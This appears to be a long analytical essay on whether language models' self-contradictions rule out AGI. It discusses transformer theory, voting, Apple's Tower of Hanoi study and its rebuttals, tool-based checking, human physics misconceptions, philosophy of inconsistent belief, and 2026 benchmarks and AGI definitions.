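Suppose a model has made thousands of claims such as "either Ann or Bob was there" and "if Ann was there, Carl wasn't". Peng and colleagues show that, if another standard conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can always tell in one pass whether a large set of such claims can all be true together. A transformer that writes out enough steps can, because the problem is solvable in polynomial time. So written reasoning could in principle let a model find contradictions in its own statements that it would miss if it answered immediately.

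These results don't show whether a trained model will contradict itself. The impossibility theorems mostly concern problems that grow without limit, whereas judging whether "out" rhymes with "soft" involves only two words, and GPT-4o got it right. Even the limit that Peng and colleagues prove for written steps is mild at realistic sizes. A single layer following a long chain of lookups needs a number of steps that grows with $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. With the constant from their proof, the bound doesn't require even one step from the 96-head layer until the list has about 2 billion entries.

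Merrill and Sabharwal's positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Their constructions also assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified normalisation step, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Even a transformer with the capacity to apply a concept correctly could use one rule to write and another to judge. And a transformer that can't follow the cups might be perfectly consistent because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

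### Repeating a question and taking a vote

The experimental evidence on written reasoning is mixed. In the Potemkin paper, the reasoning models rarely rejected their own examples but did much worse when grading answers to their own questions. In the hot mess study, variance made up a larger share of models' errors when the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make an error. If each token independently has a 99.99 percent chance of being right, a chain of 10,000 tokens has only about a 37 percent chance of being free of errors.

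A simple remedy for random slips is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If each of five independent answers is right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} q^j (1-q)^{5-j}.$$

The majority is right 94 percent of the time when $q = 0.8$, but only 32 percent of the time when $q = 0.4$, which is worse than a single answer. In the second case, adding more votes lowers the accuracy further, to about 15 percent with 25 answers.

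These figures apply to questions with two possible answers. If there are many possible wrong answers and the model spreads its errors among them, the right answer may still be the most common even if the model gives it only 40 percent of the time. We also can't tell from a model's average accuracy how much voting will help. A model that averages 80 percent will gain a lot if it is right 80 percent of the time on every question, but nothing if it always gets the same 80 percent of questions right and the rest wrong.

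Voting can increase self-contradiction. Suppose a model writes correct examples of a concept 40 percent of the time and judges examples correctly 80 percent of the time. Its verdict conflicts with its example when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 56 percent of the time. If the majority of five answers decides each task, and the wrong examples all make the same mistake, the figure rises to 66 percent, because voting makes the model more likely both to write a wrong example and to reject it.

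### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely publicised study from Apple, tested how well reasoning models follow rules over many steps. They used four puzzles in which a program can check every move:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
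- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles and failed at larger sizes than the ordinary models did, but eventually the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the reasoning models neared that point, they began to write less, even though most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

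Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models failed at about the same number of discs as before, and the same thing happened with Checker Jumping. Iman Mirzadeh told Marcus, who quotes him in Communications of the ACM, that "all it has to do is follow the steps". The result resembles a potemkin, since the model is given a correct statement of a rule and then breaks it.

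But a slip in a long procedure isn't necessarily a sign of conflicting concepts. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of a slip rises quickly. A model that made errors on 0.1 percent of moves would solve the puzzle 97 percent of the time with five discs, 77 percent with eight and only 36 percent with ten.

The results don't fit a constant error rate, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved five discs, managed seven less than 80 percent of the time, and hardly ever solved eight, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but after move 100 with ten. The longer task made the model worse at individual moves, perhaps because it had more text to keep track of or tended to give up.

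*LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these causes. The model gets the optimal strategy and has to write out each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the discs.

### Objections and reruns

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It objects that long solutions don't fit into a model's output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows only 12 or 13 discs. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long.

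This explains failures with very tall stacks, but not those with eight discs. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests they chose to stop. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made illegal moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of the 255 that eight discs require. They removed stacks of more than 12 discs from the revised paper. When *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, none cut its answer short.

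Randomness doesn't explain the collapse either. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, so that it always chose the most probable token, and it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles. With sampling on, it had solved 18 percent of them.

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across the river, so the original study had penalized models for not solving impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases but kept their conclusion, because the models had already mostly failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings.

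Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two or four people, even with 100 pairs in the four-person boat. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats a short routine can be repeated until everyone is across. But Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs in a boat for two, which the models Apple tested mostly failed, so that failure wasn't common to all reasoning models.

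Gemini did much worse on the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position, which removed the problem of long outputs. Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model worked together, performance fell from four discs onwards. The copies mostly made legal moves, but often moved discs back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

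Lawsen also objected that the models had to list every move. He instead asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always produced a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues say they didn't let models use tools such as a programming environment because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They argue that a solution found with tools would therefore show nothing about a model's reasoning. That is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, a common programming exercise. But the original test has a similar limitation, because failing to write out hundreds of moves without tools shows little about whether a model has learned the rule.

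Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, but replies that this is why people invented computers, and that forgetting doesn't excuse the failures of language models, which have gigabytes of memory. However, a model solving the puzzle can't use that memory as a notepad. It can use only its fixed weights and the text so far, and it has to find every disc's current position in that text.

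### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got language models to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move and gives it only the information needed for that move. The model returns the move and the new position, and a program passes that position to the next call. The program also discards answers that show signs of error, such as the wrong format.

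For each move, the system keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A model that got 99 percent of moves right would have almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error if it worked unaided. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move would raise that chance to about 34 percent, and a lead of four would raise it to about 99 percent. If the model were right on only 40 percent of moves, requiring a lead of four would lower its accuracy to about 16 percent of moves. Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at the IT company Cognizant, report that relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

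This suggests the models in Apple's study failed because they couldn't keep track of a long sequence of moves, not because they misunderstood what counts as a legal move. It doesn't conflict with Gemini's failure at eight discs, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for several moves at a time and didn't use voting, so a single mistake made the whole attempt fail.

The method depends on people splitting the task into steps small enough for the model to get right more often than not. This is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but much harder for the sunk cost fallacy, where most of the problem may be deciding whether someone has a good reason to stay in a job.

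### Letting another program check

Running code can remove a contradiction entirely, because a program is both a statement of a rule and the means of applying it. Beger and colleagues' models often broke rules for which they had written correct programs. They could have classified every pair of grids correctly by running those programs and comparing the outputs. If a program had been wrong, its answers would have been wrong too, but still consistent with the rule it encoded.

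A simulator can catch mistakes that a model overlooks. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B makes 22 correct moves in a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It then puts disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3, continues for about 40 more moves, and declares the puzzle solved. A few lines of code that track the top disc on each peg would have rejected move 23.

Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. The model writes its argument in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every line follows from the axioms or earlier lines. If the axioms are consistent, the checker won't accept proofs of both a claim and its negation. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, so what the model tells the user could still differ from what it proved.

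For ordinary factual claims, a system can store the model's earlier statements and compare new answers with them. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026), six language-model players compete at the board game Clue. Each holds three of the 21 cards, and they try to work out which three are hidden in an envelope by suggesting combinations and seeing some of each other's cards.

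In games without help, each player had to rely on its own written reasoning from earlier turns. In other games, a program kept a table for each player that marked every card as "yes", "no" or "maybe" for every possible holder, and added it to the player's prompt. The researchers ran six games of each kind, with three copies of each model per game. Accuracy is the average share of the three hidden cards that a player named correctly. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

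| Model | Table | Accuracy | Correct deductions per game | Wrong deductions per game | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.24 | 9.33 | 2.39 | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0.96 | 6.83 | 1.67 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 0.30 | 8.00 | 2.39 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 1.00 | 4.67 | 0.11 | 2% |

Accuracy improved enormously, but the program did much of the deducing. It ruled out possible card holders after each turn, and once only one suspect, weapon and room remained, it gave the player the solution. A player that made random suggestions and copied the program's answer might have scored just as well, but the study had no such control. Even with the table in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini got a fifth of its own deductions wrong. It made fewer wrong deductions per game mainly because it made fewer deductions overall, probably because the games ended sooner.

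Six more games mixed players with and without the table. The GPT-4o-mini players with the table scored 0.78, while those without it scored 0.89, perhaps because the players without it could learn from the others' public suggestions. With so few games, the difference may be chance, but the result does show that we can't attribute all of the improvement to a player's own table.

Gemini used the table well and GPT-4o-mini didn't, so a check helps only to the extent that the model acts on it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) finds the same problem in models that can crop or enlarge images as they reason. Across five benchmarks, the six models tested often called a tool without using what it returned, and a minority of cases accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. However, the models'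 written reasoning became shallower, and it was less coherent the more often they used tools. Higher accuracy with tools therefore doesn't show that the model's own answers have become more consistent.

A record of assertions can show that two claims conflict, but not which one is wrong. Using the record also requires recognising when differently worded sentences make the same claim, and a language model given that task may do it inconsistently.

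How much of the Potemkin benchmark a program can check varies by subject. A program can fully check most of the game theory. To verify a Nash equilibrium, for example, it only has to confirm that no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Among the literary techniques, it can count a haiku's syllables or look up a rhyme, but there is no agreed threshold for how similar two sounds must be to form a slant rhyme. For the psychological biases, it has no reference to check against, because whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy, for example, depends on the writer's reasons.

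Models failed most often at generating examples in game theory, where checking tools work best. For the biases, a second language model could judge the first model's answers, but it might make the same mistakes if it was trained on similar text.

### Language model or hybrid?

People who agree on what tools can do still disagree about which approach deserves the credit. Marcus argues that language models can at best make up for their weaknesses with "outside symbolic code", and that even this is unreliable. He treats a language model combined with symbolic components as a new paradigm, so if a model stops contradicting itself by running programs, he can count it as a neurosymbolic hybrid whose success supports his view.

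Shojaee and colleagues also separate the model from its tools. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test the student's understanding. Lawsen, by contrast, takes the programs that models wrote for the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that their reasoning was intact. Anyone who agrees could still call a system that also runs such programs a language model, one that uses a tool.

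The label fits some systems better than others. In Lawsen's test, pure language models wrote the program, but something else would have to run it. In MAKER, the model chose every move, while an ordinary program passed on positions and counted votes. In the Clue study, people programmed the rules of deduction, which is close to the kind of hybrid Marcus has long recommended. His claim to credit is stronger when people write the symbolic part than when the model does. Even a model that writes its own program, though, relies on an interpreter to handle variables exactly, an ability he has said since 1998 that neural networks lack.

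If we call these systems hybrids, it can still be true that AGI won't be a pure language model, and every repair that needs an outside program is evidence for that conclusion. But the contradictions that such a program catches are no longer evidence for the stronger conclusion that nobody can build AGI on a language model. If we call these systems language models with tools, the claim about pure models may still be true, but it no longer describes the systems people use.

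In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) quotes Marcus asking why anyone thinks these models are "the royal road to AGI" if everyone already knew that they generalise poorly. Willison answers that he cares about whether they are useful today, and that he finds reasoning models even more interesting when they have tools. Marcus replied that the models can be somewhat useful and he can still dispute claims that AGI is imminent.

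Under either label, a critic defending the claim about pure models has to show that contradictions persist even when a model can write any number of steps. The stronger claim also requires showing that these contradictions remain after outside checks.

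## How much consistency general intelligence requires

Contradictions that survive both written reasoning and outside checks would rule out AGI only if no general intelligence could have them. People are the only general intelligences we know of, and they regularly contradict themselves. Physics teachers have measured this in unusual detail because they kept meeting students who could solve hard problems with Newton's laws without believing what the laws imply.

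### Students who pass the exam

In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) describes an exam he set at Harvard in 1991. The first question was about a simple circuit with a switch and needed no calculation. The last question covered the same physics in the usual numerical form and required students to set up and solve two equations. Most physicists would call the first question easier, but 39 percent of the students did substantially worse on it than on the numerical one, 9 percent did substantially better, and 52 percent scored roughly the same on both. More than 40 percent of the students believed that closing the switch leaves the battery's current unchanged and splits it between two branches. Many of them still solved the numerical problem, using laws that contradict this belief.

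Mazur says that after a couple of months of lessons, every student can recite Newton's third law, that two objects always exert equal forces on each other. Most can also use it in calculations, but many will insist that in a collision between a heavy truck and a light car, the truck exerts the larger force. When Mazur first gave his class a test with such questions, one student asked whether to answer as he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". This student evidently had two sets of answers about force and could tell them apart.

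*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a widely used test of this kind, in which students choose between Newton's answer and commonsense alternatives. In regular Arizona high-school classes, 612 students averaged 27 percent before their physics course and 48 percent after it, on questions where guessing would score about 20 percent. At Arizona State University, the average rose from 52 to 63 percent. Hestenes and colleagues treat 80 percent as the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms, and even a regular class at Harvard averaged 77 percent.

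Only two of 16 graduate students interviewed about why things float really understood it. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but didn't know that the upward force comes from differences in pressure, and some offered very peculiar explanations.

### Whether people have potemkins

People can't have potemkins by definition. Mancoridis and colleagues write that potemkins reveal kinds of understanding that humans, "by construction, cannot exhibit". A keystone is a test that nobody passes without understanding the concept. Suppose a student recites Newton's third law, then says that in a collision a truck exerts more force on a car than the car exerts on the truck. The student looks very much like a model with a potemkin, but if a student can recite the law without understanding it, reciting the law isn't a keystone.

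Which tests are keystones is therefore an empirical question. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that nobody can pass a well-designed game theory exam without understanding Nash equilibria, but Mazur was satisfied with his own exams until he paired the questions. Nobody has measured whether many people can define the concepts in the Potemkin benchmark but not use them. If many can, the models' failures on it aren't potemkins either, though they are still failures, of a kind that teachers would recognise.

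Such failures may be less common in people than the physics results suggest. Everyone arrives in a physics class with years of experience of pushing and dropping things, which supports a rival theory of force, whereas hardly anyone starts learning about haiku with a rival theory of what one is.

The illusion of explanatory depth is a different human failing, which Rozenblit and Keil identified in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their experiment rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and answered a question that required understanding the mechanism. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people overestimate their ability to give such explanations more than other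 abilities, such as how well they can recall a film.

These people could use a zipper but not explain how it works. GPT-4o had the opposite problem with an ABAB rhyme, which it could explain but not write. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. The closest parallel in a language model is probably Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 correctly but then described its method incorrectly.

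The conjunction fallacy is a clearer case of incoherence. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two claims,

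$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

The students' judgment breaks this rule whatever Linda's real job is. Some psychologists object that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Defenders of language models make a similar objection when they blame a contradiction on the wording of a prompt. Wording does affect people's answers, since far fewer people made the mistake when a similar question asked for numbers of people instead of percentages.

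### Patterned and correctable errors

Critics of language models can reply that humans make a different kind of error. Mancoridis and colleagues call the space of human misunderstandings "predictable and sparse", and the physics tests partly support this description. Hestenes and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on their test into 28 misconceptions, such as the belief that heavier objects fall faster. Students who hold these misconceptions can score worse than they would by guessing, because the wrong options match their beliefs.

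But human misconceptions are less consistent than always writing haikus with lines of five, eight and five syllables. Hestenes and colleagues describe commonsense beliefs about motion as vague, with meanings that change with the situation. Students may use "force", "energy" and "power" interchangeably. It would be hard to represent such a student with a single wrong function $f$ that gives the same answer in every context.

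People can also correct their misconceptions, but it takes work. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 physics courses with 6,542 students, nearly all of them from before-and-after tests like the Force Concept Inventory. He measured each course by the share of the possible improvement that its class achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}.$$

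The 14 traditional courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 interactive courses, in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback, averaged 0.48. A class that started at 48 percent would finish at about 60 percent with traditional teaching and 73 percent with interactive teaching. No course reached 0.7. Hake acknowledges that teachers with good results were more likely to send them in, so the figure for interactive courses may be too high.

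Some corrections are much faster. Mazur has students answer a question alone, spend a minute or two trying to convince their neighbours, and then answer again. On a question about buoyancy, 29 percent of the class switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 3 percent did the reverse.

Humans and language models can both improve, as Alpaca did after consistency fine-tuning, but they may differ in whether the correction lasts. A student who finally accepts the third law will probably still accept it next week. A deployed model with fixed weights will start its next conversation without anything it learned in this one, unless its developers retrain it or other software stores the correction and adds it to the prompt.

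### Inconsistent but rational

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two conflicting beliefs would be committed to believing everything. People don't reason that way, and the philosopher David Lewis used a mistake of his own to explain why in his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis suggested that they had belonged to different, overlapping fragments of his mind, which guided him on different occasions. He drew conclusions within a fragment, so the contradiction did little harm. When he put the three beliefs together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast to southwest.

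Another philosopher, Christopher Cherniak, argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no finite mind could avoid such conflicts altogether. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false. 138 independent beliefs have $2^{138}$ combinations. Even a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Cherniak therefore required only that a rational agent sometimes eliminate inconsistencies among its beliefs.

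Failing to connect beliefs can be dangerous. Cherniak gives the example of a man who knows that flames ignite petrol, but strikes a match to look into a petrol tank. He can blow himself up without holding any contradictory beliefs, simply by failing to connect two things he knows when both matter.

On this view, we should judge a system by how often it notices a conflict that bears on what it is doing, and whether it then repairs the conflict, rather than by whether it is free of contradictions. GPT-4o passes part of this test. Just as Lewis could work out the direction of the railway, GPT-4o correctly judged that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", but only after somebody asked. Nothing made it apply that judgement while it was writing the poem.

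An ordinary consistency score can't measure how well a system corrects its own mistakes, because a system that never notices them may score as well as one that repairs them. To measure this, researchers would have to plant a contradiction in a longer task without mentioning it, then see whether the system found it, fixed it, and avoided it the next time.

However, Cherniak's requirement is too weak to settle the argument about AGI, because he was asking what it takes to count as having beliefs at all. A system that repaired one in a thousand of its contradictions might qualify, but it would be too unreliable to keep a company's accounts.

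### How unrepaired errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a system makes an unrepaired error on 1 percent of them, and any such error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the system will succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. If a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.1 percent and the chance of success rises to about 90 percent. In general, for $n$ steps, an error rate of $e$ and a check that catches a share $c$ of the errors,

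$$P(\text{success}) = \big[1 - e(1-c)\big]^n.$$

With the same check, the system would complete a 1,000-step task only 37 percent of the time. To get back to 90 percent, it would have to catch 99 errors in 100.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A system with the same average error rate might do nine tasks in ten perfectly and make errors on 10 percent of the steps in the tenth. It would complete about 90 percent of tasks without any check, but it would almost always fail the rest, however often it repeated them. Assuming independence can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may lead to others and longer tasks can make each step harder, as seems to have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi. The calculation also assumes that the check never spoils a correct step and catches every kind of mistake equally well.

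This means that $t$, the highest contradiction rate a system could show and still count as AGI, depends on the length of the tasks. For an 80 percent chance of success, the rate of unrepaired errors per step can be about 2.2 percent over 10 steps, but only about 0.2 percent over 100. Contradictions also aren't the same as harmful errors. A model that writes a good line of verse and later wrongly rejects it in a separate conversation has contradicted itself without harming the poem.

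### What the systems of late 2026 can do

By late 2026, the best systems could complete some very long chains of reasoning. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

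It is hard to see how a system could solve such hard math problems if its mathematical concepts conflicted badly and it couldn't repair the damage. Still, a high score on hard problems doesn't show how often Astra would contradict itself on easy ones. Experts also make mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reports that Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

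ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the spot. The player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment. People can solve all the environments, while the best model scored about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context, so the foundation treats the Standard score as the fair comparison with other models.

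The 99.9 percent score is evidence against the stronger of the critics' two conclusions, that nobody can build AGI on a language model whatever else the system contains. If Astra has conflicting representations, they didn't stop the combined system from learning these environments. The score is much weaker evidence about a pure language model, because outside software helped manage the model's memory. A model that lost track of what it had already tried would do worse with the Standard harness even if all its concepts were consistent, so the 37-point gap between the two scores doesn't measure conflicting concepts.

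The same caution applies to any system that runs programs to check its work. Its failures are just as hard to interpret, since the fault could lie in the model, the tools or the interface between them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates this "time horizon" at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. There seems to be no published time horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

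An employee who failed at half of their longer assignments would not last long in most jobs. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its horizon at a success rate $q$ is

$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}.$$

A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes. These figures are illustrations rather than METR's estimates, since real tasks have easy and hard parts, but they show how much a model's horizon can shrink when we require more reliability.

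METR's more demanding 80 percent horizon is also growing fast, with a doubling time of 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). At that rate, and with the same simple model, the 80 percent horizon would reach the present 50 percent horizon in about seven months, and the 99 percent horizon would reach it in a little over two years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or whether the rarest errors will be the hardest to remove.

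### What the definitions of AGI demand

Whether this is reliable enough for AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several kinds of definition. The last column of the table gives the paper's verdicts, and the column before it is an interpretation of what each kind of definition implies about consistency.

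| Kind of definition | What an AGI must do | Consistency it requires | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Do better than an educated adult on many tasks | Enough for a good average score | Yes |
| Levels of capability | Match people across a broad range of tasks | About as much as people have | No |
| Psychometric | Match an educated adult on every tested ability | High on each ability, including lasting corrections | No |
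| Skill acquisition | Learn new tasks efficiently | Enough not to hinder learning | No |
| Economic | Replace human labour | Enough for employers, with tools allowed | Undecided |

Only the performance definition gives a "yes", as expected, because the claim is phrased in its terms. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and acknowledges that others need to test the method. He also relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the ARC-AGI test then in use scored 24 percent. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make the "no" for skill acquisition look much less certain, although the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

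The psychometric definition in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit about what an AGI must be able to do. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas worth 10 points each, so an AGI would score 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

None of the ten areas directly measures whether a system agrees with its own earlier answers. Avoiding made-up facts is worth four points and long-term memory storage is worth ten, and both models scored zero on each. Long-term memory storage includes applying a person's corrections consistently over time without a reminder. That is very close to the lasting repair Lewis made to his beliefs about the railway, so a system that can fix a contradiction but makes it again the next day loses points under this definition.

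Tools don't fully make up for these weaknesses under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds that hide a missing ability "capability contortions", such as using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. They would presumably apply the term to a pronouncing dictionary that stopped GPT-4o from printing "soft". An economic definition allows such workarounds, since an employer cares about the finished work. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit, a definition that sets no limit on contradictions.

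The psychometric standard is also higher than "educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastery of everything tested, which most people with a degree could not achieve. One sample question asks for the net force on an object moving at constant velocity. The answer is zero, but the Force Concept Inventory lists the belief that motion requires a force among its 28 misconceptions, and some of Mazur's students could have gotten the question wrong for that reason.

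Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust and reliable competence, and that newer definitions have weakened it. They cite a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which we can write as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well an agent $\pi$ can expect to do in an environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. This does reward success across many environments. But it is a weighted average with no minimum for any single environment and no separate penalty for contradictions. An agent could fail badly in some complicated environments and still score well overall. So the definition supports their emphasis on breadth better than their emphasis on reliability.

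*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as a standard. It argues that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. By that measure, a contradiction matters only if it slows that adaptation.

Marcus has endorsed two different standards. The definition he signed with Hendrycks and colleagues compares machines with an educated adult, while the AGI he has said he wants would combine the strengths of people and machines. Under the second standard, language models can't be defended by pointing out that physics students contradict themselves too. But a system as consistent as the people who built it could then still fall short of AGI.
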